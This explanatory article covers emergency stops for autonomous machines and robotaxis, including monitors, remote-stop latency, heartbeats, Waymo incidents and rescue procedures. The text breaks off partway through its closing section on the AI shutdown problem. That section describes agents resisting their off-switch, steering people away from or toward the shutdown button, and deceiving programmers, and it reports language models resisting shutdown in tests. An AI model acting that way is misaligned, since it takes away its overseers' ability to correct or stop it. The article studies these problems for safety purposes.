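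Regular tests matter because a broken monitor looks just like one that has found nothing wrong. If a monitor fails silently once in 10,000 hours on average and is tested every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action about 5 per cent of the time. Testing it every 10 hours reduces this to 0.05 per cent. When Auto GCAS detects a fault in a system it relies on, it disengages and leaves the flying to the pilot. A driverless truck has no pilot, so it should stop if it loses its monitor.

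### Whether a simple monitor can perceive enough

A monitor simple enough to verify may be too simple to recognise danger. Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that most safety systems have too little information about the robot, its surroundings and its task, so they default to worst-case assumptions and stop too often. He wants a layer that uses context to slow or reroute the robot before resorting to a stop. FORT sells safety controls for robots and would benefit from this change, but experimental evidence supports his complaint.

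*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifiable lidar monitor in a driving simulator, with an AI made unable to detect one obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the AI alone hit it in all ten runs, and the monitor prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the monitor often braked anyway, and the car completed only one route in ten. That rose to seven in ten once the monitor could use the AI's lane detection.

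Borrowing from the AI weakens the monitor's independence. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the borrowed function is independent of the one the monitor guards. They rule out borrowing any earlier processing step that the AI's obstacle detector also relies on, since one fault there could mislead both the detector and the monitor. Their own test case seems to conflict with this rule, because the lane and obstacle outputs came from the same end-to-end network. A fault in a shared part could hide a pedestrian from the AI and make the monitor place that pedestrian in the wrong lane. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary.

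A monitor's limited perception is sometimes an advantage. Uber's software detected something on the road 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification. A monitor that braked for any solid object in the lane would not have needed to classify it. When the woman was first partly in the lane, the car was about 28 m from the point of impact and, braking at 7 m/s², needed about 27 m to stop. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

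The same monitor would not have helped the woman under the Cruise car, because she was no longer in front of it. It also cannot predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Recognising such dangers requires richer perception, which for now means a learned system that is not guaranteed to detect them.

A machine can use both kinds of monitor by slowing down when the learned one detects a possible danger and stopping when the simple one detects anything solid within braking distance. Slowing down usually does less harm than stopping, so it warrants a lower threshold. If needless slowing does a tenth of the harm of a needless stop, the threshold falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Slowing down also shortens the braking distance, so fewer harmless objects fall within it and trigger a stop.

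## Remote stops: delay, lost connections and misuse

A person watching from elsewhere may recognise a danger that no onboard monitor covers, for example when a police officer is waving traffic back from a gas leak. To stop the machine, that person needs a radio link, which adds delay and sometimes fails. Someone unauthorised may also try to use the link.

Remote stops for driverless vehicles go back at least to the races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Every vehicle had to carry a wireless emergency stop. Officials could use it to pause a vehicle, which could later continue by itself, or to disable the vehicle. They monitored only a few vehicles on a closed course, whereas a robotaxi company may have thousands on public streets.

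### Who can stop a robotaxi from a distance

With remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or permission to a vehicle that still drives itself. With remote driving, that person steers and brakes the vehicle directly. A remote stop alone is simpler than either, because the operator sends a single command and needs no steering wheel or video, but the command must take effect whatever the vehicle's own software is doing.

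In February and March 2026, seven US companies described their remote operations in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its remote staff can only offer information and advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, draws on the letters and on later correspondence about delays.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
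|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise the truck | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path, or direct the car to stop | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, move the car a short distance, or drive it slowly as a last resort | Not disclosed |
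| Waymo | Advise, or in rare cases prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Only Tesla allows remote driving. Its staff may take over when other options have failed and the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and may then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). In early February, a Tesla executive had told lawmakers that the controls for going, stopping and steering "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. That may be compatible with remote driving, because Tesla also wrote in its letter that the car's own driving system has to grant the access.

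All seven companies claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This protects the public from a remote assistant's mistakes, but an emergency stop has to override every other function. Software that has missed a danger may also reject advice to stop for it. Only Motional's letter mentions directing a car to stop, and the driving software still controls how the car does so. None of the letters describes a remote stop that bypasses the driving software, but Markey did not ask about one directly, so a company could have one without having mentioned it.

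The vehicles do not always reject bad advice. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

A remote stop also requires someone to notice the danger. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They respond when a car sends a request for help rather than watching the cars continuously, and Waymo says they answer in "a matter of seconds". If every car sent a request at once and each took ten seconds to answer, the last car would wait about seven minutes.

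Waymo aims to alert its staff within about a tenth of a second after a collision, but it has designed the car to pull over with or without their confirmation. The Cruise car that dragged a woman along the road in 2023 also pulled over before anyone had looked. Waymo's letter mentions no exception for collisions where somebody might be under the car.

### From the operator's screen to the brakes

There is a short delay before a remote operator sees the road, and another before the car responds to the operator. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both delays on a research car in Luxembourg. They used motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and the car's to time how long a steering movement took to reach the car, and a light in front of the car's camera to time how long the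 image took to reach the operator's end. The table breaks down the delays they measured on a commercial 5G network.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| The camera captures a picture and passes it on | 120 ms |
| The car's computer prepares the video | 39 ms |
| The network carries the video | 15 ms |
| The operator's computer processes the video | 10.5 ms |
| The screen displays it | 8 ms |
| The operator's steering wheel registers a movement | 5 ms |
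| The operator's computer prepares the command | 10 ms |
| The network carries the command | 10 ms |
| The car's computer processes the command | 10 ms |
| The car's steering responds | 270 ms |

The total delay is about half a second, not counting the operator's reaction time. The network accounts for only 25 ms. Switching from 4G to 5G reduced the median total from 516 to 498 ms, so a faster camera or faster controls in the car could help much more than a faster network. Provost and colleagues estimated the camera and steering times by subtracting everything else from the total. They tested steering on a parked car, and brakes may respond faster or slower.

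If the brakes take as long to respond as the steering did, the equipment delays braking by 0.5 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards an obstacle 30 m away has to start braking within 1.17 seconds to avoid hitting it, which leaves the operator about 0.67 seconds to notice the obstacle, decide and press the button. US road engineers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to perceive a hazard and react. An operator who took that long would need about 55 m to stop the car from 50 km/h, and could stop it within 30 m only if it were travelling at about 30 km/h or less.

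Delays can also rise well above their average. In an earlier test on a modified Kia, described in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) found an average delay of 202 ms between camera and screen, with peaks above 300 ms. A command and its reply took 47 ms on average and up to 120 ms. They considered their system safe for remote driving only below 20 km/h. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports a shorter delay between camera and screen, mostly 150 to 160 ms, with a 5G network adding another 18 to 20 ms.

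Much of this delay disappears if the person can see the machine directly and needs only to stop it. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot whose handheld wireless stop costs less than €90. Its developers switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings. The signal took 8 ms on average with a clear line of sight and 33 ms through a stone wall, or 249 ms when only the long-range radio was working. They timed how long motor power took to return after the stop was released, because the voltage falls slowly when the power is cut. The figures therefore measure the radio link's delay, not how quickly the robot comes to rest.

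The command also has to reach something that can stop the machine when its main computer has failed. The research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025) has a certified wireless stop that removes the turning force from its motors and is independent of its other fault responses. On the remote-controlled wheelchair in *AVD* (2026), the emergency stop bypasses the main computer but relies on a separate safety controller. A fault in that controller could disable both the stop button and the timer that checks the link.

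### Heartbeats

A heartbeat makes a machine stop when its remote link breaks, but only after a set period of silence, τ (tau).

The machine also has to check that each signal is new. Otherwise, a frozen transmitter that kept repeating its last message would appear to be working. The Siemens humanoid cell numbers its messages and checks them for errors. In ZeloS, the main module stops the vehicle if it loses contact with a drive module, and a drive module triggers a stop if it receives no commands.

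A heartbeat shows that the equipment is working, but not that anyone is paying attention, because the computer can keep sending it while the operator is asleep. Where safety depends on the operator watching, the equipment needs another check, such as a switch that the operator has to keep holding.

After a link fails, a machine moving at speed v can travel another v·τ before it reacts, on top of its usual stopping distance. A shorter timeout τ reduces this extra distance but makes the machine stop for brief interruptions that would have ended by themselves.

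Suppose the link drops out N times in a given period, and the average dropout lasts m seconds. If short dropouts are more common than long ones in the usual exponential pattern, the expected number of needless stops is

N·e^(−τ/m)

The table shows the result for a car travelling at 50 km/h, with 20 dropouts an hour lasting half a second on average.

| Silence allowed (τ) | Extra travel | Needless stops |
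|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 11 an hour |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 7 an hour |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 3 an hour |
| 2 s | 27.8 m | One every 3 hours |
| 3 s | 41.7 m | One every 20 hours |

If the company will accept one needless stop in a ten-hour shift, then 200·e^(−τ/0.5) = 1, which gives a τ of about 2.6 seconds. At 50 km/h the car would travel 37 m in that time before it began to brake. At 10 km/h it would travel only 7 m, so a slow vehicle can tolerate a much less reliable link.

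Better communications ease the trade-off. Halving the average dropout would halve the τ that the company needs. Athena's handheld stop uses three radio links at once, and the robot cuts motor power only if it has received nothing on any of them for 300 ms. This prevents many needless stops without a longer τ, provided the links don't all fail together. The long-range radio sends about nine messages a second, so if it is the only link working, losing two messages in a row is enough to stop the robot.

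Some dropouts are too long for this approach. The driverless racing car in *HALO* (2025) has to cross known dead zones in its radio network, so it tolerates ten seconds without a heartbeat, during which it would cover more than 550 m at 200 km/h. Such a long allowance is defensible on a closed track with a car that can still drive itself, but a remotely driven car in a city would be without a driver for those ten seconds.

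A machine can also respond to a lost connection in stages. AVD's design puts the wheelchair into neutral after half a second without a signal and applies the brakes a second later. This may spare the passenger a jolt when the link fails briefly, but the chair might roll in neutral on a slope. The developers have specified this response but have not reported testing it.

### What machines do when the link fails

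The right response depends on what the machine can still do by itself and where it is.

| Machine | Typical response to a lost link | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless mining truck | Stops on the haul road | Other traffic, or a steep slope |
| Drone | Returns to its starting point, lands or ends the flight | An obstacle on the way, or people below |
| Robotaxi | Keeps driving until it finds a place to stop | Nobody can stop it remotely in the meantime |
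| Remotely driven car | Brakes in its lane | A collision from behind |
| Humanoid in the Siemens cell | Balances to a standstill | A fall, if the balancing software fails |

A mine can keep other vehicles away from a stopped truck, so stopping on the spot usually makes sense there. A drone in the air has no similarly safe way to stop in place. It can fly back if it can still determine its position, or land if the ground below is clear. Deliberately ending the flight, for example by cutting the motors, is reasonable only if a crash there would do less harm than flying on.

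A robotaxi that loses its connection can still use its own driving system. Waymo says its cars can keep driving safely without a link until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and an Aurora truck that gets no reply to a request for help might pull off the motorway. The three companies do not say in their letters how long the vehicle waits first. During the wait and the manoeuvre, only the vehicle or somebody near it can trigger an emergency stop.

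A remotely driven car may have no such system, so it loses its driver when it loses the link. Many designs then make it brake immediately to a standstill. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on the driver behind. They took about 186,000 scenes of one vehicle following another from drone recordings of a straight city street, and simulated a lost link in the vehicle in front. The driver behind could see the brake lights but could not anticipate the braking.

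The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision. The ranges come from two different models of how people brake.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Front car brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These figures aren't crash rates for real roads, because many of the scenes show the same pair of vehicles a moment apart, and the study did not estimate how often links fail while somebody is following closely. The simulated drivers also had no automatic emergency braking and never braked harder than 3.4 m/s² in the main tests. But when Brettin and colleagues let both vehicles brake at 6.5 m/s², with a reaction time of only one second, about 10 per cent of scenes still ended in a collision, so stopping in the lane can be dangerous even at city speeds.

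Braking more gently helps the driver behind but endangers anyone in front. At 50 km/h, halving the deceleration from 3.4 to 1.7 m/s² increases the braking distance from 28 m to about 57 m. Other researchers have proposed a "free corridor", a stretch of road ahead that the operator always keeps clear so that the car can stop within it. The corridor doesn't protect the driver behind, and a pedestrian can still step into it after the link has failed.

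Existing driver aids can't take over either. Automatic emergency braking only reacts to imminent collisions, and lane-keeping and cruise control need somebody to supervise them. A remotely driven car in fast traffic therefore needs enough automation to find a safer place to stop. Without it, the car should go slowly. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car braking at 3.4 m/s² stops in about 3 m.

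### Forged and blocked stops

Anyone can press the stop button beside an escalator, and as Perez points out, pressing it without cause can injure riders. But a person has to be there to press it, and it stops only one escalator. A remote stop may work from far away and on many machines at once. An attacker could forge a stop command and leave a truck on a level crossing or a passenger stranded in a dangerous place, or block a genuine command and keep a dangerous machine running.

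A heartbeat protects against blocking by making the machine stop when the link goes silent, but it also lets anyone who can silence the link force a stop. Encryption doesn't prevent that, because the machine responds to the absence of a message. The automatic response therefore has to be safe enough that forcing it does little harm. A mining truck may be able to stop on the haul road, but a car on a motorway needs to pull over.

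One way to keep intruders from driving a vehicle is to provide no remote controls. Aurora says that neither its staff nor outsiders can remotely control one of its trucks on the road, because its driving system does not allow remote steering, braking or acceleration. But a truck without remote access to its brakes also lacks a remote emergency stop that works when the driving system is at fault. A compromise is a channel that can carry only a stop command, since an intruder who got into it could strand the truck but couldn't steer it into anyone.

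Such a channel has to verify who sent a command, whether that person has permission, which machine should obey and whether the command is still current. The companies' letters describe several relevant safeguards for remote assistance:

- May Mobility requires the vehicle and the equipment contacting it to authenticate each other, and its system blocks expired or unauthorised commands.
- Tesla and Waymo require staff to prove their identity with a hardware device as well as another credential.
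- Waymo gives each employee only the functions for which that person has qualified, and enforces this through systems that the employee cannot change.
- Zoox uses a private wireless network that only its authorised devices can join.

In 2025, Waymo commissioned an outside audit that covered its remote assistance programme and cybersecurity. The other information here comes mostly from the companies themselves, and the letters include no results from attempts to defeat the safeguards.

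Similar requirements apply to wireless controls for industrial machines. The international standard for these controls distinguishes between an emergency stop, a general safe stop and an automatic stop (IEC, 2017). A draft revision calls for measures to prevent unauthorised use and to verify that a command affects only the intended machine (IEC, 2025).

Security checks can also block a genuine stop command. An operator who has lost a security key, or whose credentials expired overnight, may be unable to stop a truck that is heading towards someone. Operators should therefore log in at the start of a shift, not during an emergency. A stop button on the machine needs no login, because anyone close enough to press it may be in danger. Restarting should require stricter checks than stopping, because a forged restart could set the machine moving while someone is underneath it.

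A command to stop a whole fleet needs further limits, because sending it to all of Waymo's cars by mistake could block roads in six cities at once. A company could require a second person to approve a fleet-wide stop, send the command to one area at a time and have the cars pull over instead of braking where they are. These precautions take time, so they should never delay an order to stop a single car. One employee should be able to give that order immediately, since a mistake would affect only one street.

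Verifying identity is harder when an AI agent decides for itself whose orders to follow. Perez reports that one agent shut down for a stranger who was using its owner's display name. A language model that controls a robot should not have to judge from a conversation who may stop it. A separate safety controller can check the sender's credentials and stop the robot, whether or not the model would have obeyed.

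## When a person has to stop or move the machine by hand

If a machine hasn't stopped itself and no remote operator has stopped it, somebody nearby has to. A bystander may only need to press a button, which takes no training. A maintenance worker may have to come within the machine's reach, a firefighter may have to disable a driverless car before climbing into it, and a towing crew may have to haul the car away. These jobs take training, and with a robotaxi they often need the company's cooperation too.

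### Bystanders and stop buttons

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

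Two people were willing to help and pulled at him briefly, but they moved on and left the steps running. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. An accident is different from a fight, but the study makes indifference a less likely explanation. The riders may not have noticed the button, or may not have thought they were allowed to use it.

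On 31 July another rider's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station. According to WHDH (2026), this time the person ahead of her pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) records that a manager at a Washington station shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after somebody fell, and the injured person could then walk down with help. The speed of the stop was not the only difference between these accidents, but someone whose clothing is tight around the neck has only minutes to be freed.

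The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders approaching an escalator to look for the stop buttons at its top and bottom. Escalators are among the easiest large machines to stop, because the button is in a predictable place and pressing it is usually safe. A passer-by may not know where the button is on an unfamiliar humanoid robot, or whether pressing it will make the robot fall on someone.

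People who work near a machine may not know how to stop it. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over the safety fence around a robot and accidentally set it moving. The arm crushed him. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues didn't know that (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). They had to watch until somebody managed to switch it off.

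### Working within a machine's reach

Urada had gone in to repair the robot. Posch describes two other early deaths that also happened during routine jobs. In 1979 Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, because the automated system had a fault. A one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running killed him, and half an hour passed before anyone found him. In 1984 an American operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, three weeks after finishing a one-week robotics course. The back end of a robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him.

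None of these jobs was an emergency, so there was time for a full lockout before anyone went in. A rescue may not leave enough time for one.

Putting the stop button on the robot itself can make stopping it more dangerous, because a person has to get close to press it. Pupper v3 documentation's *Safety* describes a small four-legged robot with an emergency switch on its back, and advises people not to touch the robot while it is moving. Breaking that advice to reach the switch is a minor risk with a small, light robot, but could be a serious one with a flailing 66 kg humanoid. University of Melbourne's *Operational Health & Safety* tells users of its robot dog never to try to restrain it physically. A large robot therefore needs a stop that people can reach from outside its range, such as a handheld control or a button at the edge of the work area. A button on the body is still worth having,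 since someone pinned by the robot may be unable to reach any other.

Stopping a robot arm can leave a person trapped under it. ABB's *Emergency release of the robot's arm* explains that rescuers can release the brakes with buttons on the robot and then push a smaller arm away by hand. They may need an overhead crane to move a larger one. Before releasing the brakes, they have to make sure the arm's weight won't press harder on the trapped person.

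The wrist joints of the arm described in Mecademic's *User Manual* go free after an emergency stop, which reduces the risk of pinning someone. But the tool on the end may then sink slowly under its own weight and cause an injury. Because locked joints carry a different risk, that of trapping a person, rescuers need to know whether the joints are locked or free before they touch the arm.

### A robot that bystanders can disable by force

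The Californian company Satyress Robotics is developing ThreeHalves, a robot that people could stop by damaging it. The robot has a humanlike torso on a four-legged body, stands just under 7 feet (2.1 m) tall and weighs about 240 pounds (109 kg). An operator within sight of the robot controls it with a joystick, and it can carry tools such as a chainsaw.

The robot is meant to halt when someone raises a palm, according to Electronics For You, and it has an emergency stop button on its stomach. If the air tanks in its chest and on its back lose pressure, pins lock all of its joints, so a person could immobilise the robot by piercing a tank. Images on the company's website suggest using a knife or a gun. A representative told The Debrief (*It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*) that no software or control system can be guaranteed never to fail. The representative said piercing a tank locks the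 brakes from a distance without necessarily wrecking the robot.

The principle is sound because the locks need no working computer and engage when pressure is lost, so a leak also stops the robot. In a description quoted by 80 Level, Satyress says that four legs with friction brakes hold the robot up without using power while it is still, and make it more stable than a two-legged robot if motor control fails. That would make it close to fail-passive, unlike a humanoid.

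The methods of triggering the locks are less convincing. Anyone pressing the stomach button would be within reach of the robot's arms, one of which may be holding the chainsaw. Shooting a tank requires a gun and a clear line of fire, and a miss could hit a bystander. Locking the joints would not by itself switch off a petrol chainsaw. ThreeHalves is also not yet a working robot. Satyress is still testing components and says a commercial version is more than two years away, so it has not shown that the pins can stop the robot mid-stride without tipping it over.

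A simpler protection is that the robot is awkward indoors, so a person might escape it by going through a door. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a standard doorway would slow the robot substantially and larger horns could keep it from getting through at all.

### Disabling and moving a driverless car

A firefighter who leans into a stopped robotaxi needs to know that it won't drive off. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) sets out a procedure for the company's Jaguar I-PACE.

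Responders first contact Waymo by calling a 24-hour hotline or scanning a code on a front side window. They give their agency and the car's number, licence plate and location. Waymo's staff can then confirm that the car will stay where it is.

Responders can also keep the car from driving itself by opening a door, because it will not drive itself while any door is open. If the doors are locked, Waymo can unlock them remotely, or a responder who needs to get in immediately can break a window. At least one door must stay open until somebody has turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. The car can still roll, so the guide also calls for chocks under the wheels. An open door is visible to everyone at the scene, but unlike a lock on an isolating switch, it stops protecting them if somebody absent-mindedly shuts it.

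To drive the car out of the way, a responder needs manual mode, which only Waymo can authorise. The responder requests it through the hotline or by pressing a button on the steering wheel, and provides identification if Waymo asks for it. If the responder can change gear, the car is in manual mode. Until then, the responder cannot operate the gear selector or parking brake, and the start-stop button will not turn the car off.

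If the button still doesn't work, responders can cut the power. They should first open the bonnet, the boot and all the doors, because the boot latch is electrical. Then they can cut two cables at the front 12-volt battery and remove a piece of each. A separate switch under the rear seat disconnects the high-voltage battery, but the battery stays charged. If it catches fire, the fire can take up to 24 hours to put out. The guide suggests that firefighters consider letting it burn while they protect whatever is nearby.

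A tow crew should carry the car on a flatbed truck, with its key inside, its electrical system on and its steering unlocked. The crew first has to shift the transmission out of Park, which requires 12-volt power, so a firefighter who cuts the cables to make the car safe may also make it harder to remove.

| Task | Can responders do it without Waymo? |
|---|---|
| Keep the car from driving itself | Yes, by opening a door |
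| Keep it from rolling | Yes, with chocks |
| Turn it off with its own button | No, it must be in manual mode |
| Cut the power | Yes, with tools and some training |
| Drive it out of the way | No, it must be in manual mode |
| Tow or push it away | In an emergency, but probably with damage to its sensors |

Requiring Waymo's permission presumably keeps passengers and thieves from taking over the car. Responders can immobilise the car by themselves, but they have to reach Waymo by phone before they can drive it. Even the more than 35,000 first responders Waymo says it has trained in person can't authorise manual mode themselves.

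San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a Waymo car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. They take the controls only if Waymo's staff can't move the car remotely and have agreed to release it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation started a power cut that blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and stranded Waymo's cars. Remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

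| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about another Waymo car, which is blocking a street near a fire |
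| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
| 17:55 | Staff call again about the ambulance; Waymo suspends its service at about this time |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A car waiting at a dark junction poses little danger to its own passengers, and by the usual definitions it has reached a minimal risk condition. The risk fell on a patient elsewhere, whom the car could not detect. The harm a stopped car did depended on which street it was in and how many other cars had stopped at the same time.

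Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

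Waymo objects that its total includes ordinary waits in traffic, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. The city can't check either claim because Waymo treats the length and location of each stop as confidential. At a hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

The city's records are incomplete too, because its staff had more urgent work than documenting robotaxis. The records still list 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one bus or train by 41 minutes. According to the records, responders moved cars themselves in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of only two.

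The hotline was the weak point in the procedure. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The emergency that stopped the cars had also raised 911 calls by about 40 per cent, so the dispatchers waiting for Waymo were badly needed on other calls. Waymo had some warning. During an incident in June 2025, five calls totalling 38 minutes failed to get an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

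Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and that tow operators spent hours hauling Waymo cars away. Some of the cars were blocking one another. An essay from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

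### What Waymo changed

Three days after the power cut, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. By the end of January, it had set up an alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there make fewer requests. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. It said it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. Both sides agreed that the city's responders were having to move too many cars.

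The new alert and the blackout setting address the cause of the December stoppage. They should help in another power cut, but the cars will now cross more dark junctions without a person checking. Neither change helps a car that is physically unable to move.

### Flat batteries on 4 July

On 4 July 2026, crews had to tow several Waymo cars that had run out of charge in traffic as a large crowd tried to drive home from a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Radio Big Boy's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) describes videos of at least a dozen stationary Waymo cars, and The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) puts the number in the dozens.

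People saw cars sit still for as long as 20 minutes, and Waymo staff and firefighters took several hours to get through the jam and clear them (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). One man waited nearly two hours for crews to remove the cars in front of him. Some people were stuck for more than three hours (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). Drivers got out to shout at the cars and found nobody inside.

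In a statement quoted by EVwire, Waymo blamed heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. Those explain the jam, but a company can plan for long jams. Suppose a waiting car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kW. Three hours in traffic would then use 9 kWh, so a car that joined the queue with less than that would run out of charge in the road, and a remote assistant couldn't get it moving. Waymo could keep a larger reserve on nights when it expects crowds, and send cars to charge before the roads fill up.

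In December, most of the stopped cars cleared the road themselves because they still had power and working software. If ten crews each took half an hour per car, they could retrieve 63 cars in a little over three hours, but all 829 would take about 41 hours, even if traffic never delayed the crews. A fleet-wide emergency stop that shut the cars down in place could therefore block streets for days unless somebody could safely restart them.

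## Why an AI agent might resist its off-switch, and the proposed remedies

The stops described so far can fail because a part breaks, a radio link drops or nobody answers the phone. A capable AI agent could also make a stop fail on purpose if staying on would help it achieve its goal. Theorists have spent more than a decade looking for designs that remove that incentive.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

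An AI agent might resist its off-switch even without a survival instinct, because staying on helps with almost any goal. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021) that reduces this to counting. In a simple example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several places to go, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. For most possible goals, a patient agent does best by avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is only one of the many states it could end up in. If it could settle in any of ten states, including shutdown, then shutdown would be the best choice for only about one in ten goals picked at random.

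However, developers don't pick goals at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a trained agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these could outweigh the benefit of staying on. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI could destroy humanity because nobody could switch it off. For that to happen, an agent would have to resist shutdown even when it was about to cause a catastrophe that would ruin most of its other goals. A mining truck could kill someone with far less resistance, for example by delaying a stop by two seconds to finish a manoeuvre.

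In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models, including one directing a robot, sometimes resisted shutdown. Other researchers attribute this behavior to ambiguous instructions.

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that accepts shutdown, is honest with its programmers, maintains its safety measures, and keeps itself and any agents it builds open to correction. A robot that stops whenever someone presses its button would still not meet this definition if it talked people out of pressing the button or did not report that the button's wire had come loose.

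### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues tested this idea in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent earns its normal score if they don't press the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if they do.

Suppose a robot expects to score 100 points if it carries on, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The robot can give up 5 points' worth of work to either cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. The table shows its expected score.

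| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **75** | **90.5** | 54.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | **125** | 100.5 | **144.5** |

The robot does best by keeping people from the button if the reward is 50, and by getting them to press it if the reward is 150. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between about 89 and 101. If tampering carried no penalty, the reward would have to be exactly 100.

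Soares and colleagues point out that if the reward for being shut down is too high, an agent that cannot press its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

The designers could instead keep adjusting the reward for being switched off so that it always equals the value of carrying on. This technique, which Stuart Armstrong developed, makes the agent indifferent to the button. But because the agent gains nothing from a working button, it has no reason to repair a broken one.

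Penalising deception doesn't solve the problem either. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for methods that their definition of deception missed. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They want a design that never gives the agent an incentive to deceive its programmers.

### The off-switch game

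Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give a robot a reason to keep its switch working. Their robot has the goal of doing what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and it has three options:

- It can act at once without consulting the person, which has an expected value of E[U].
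- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
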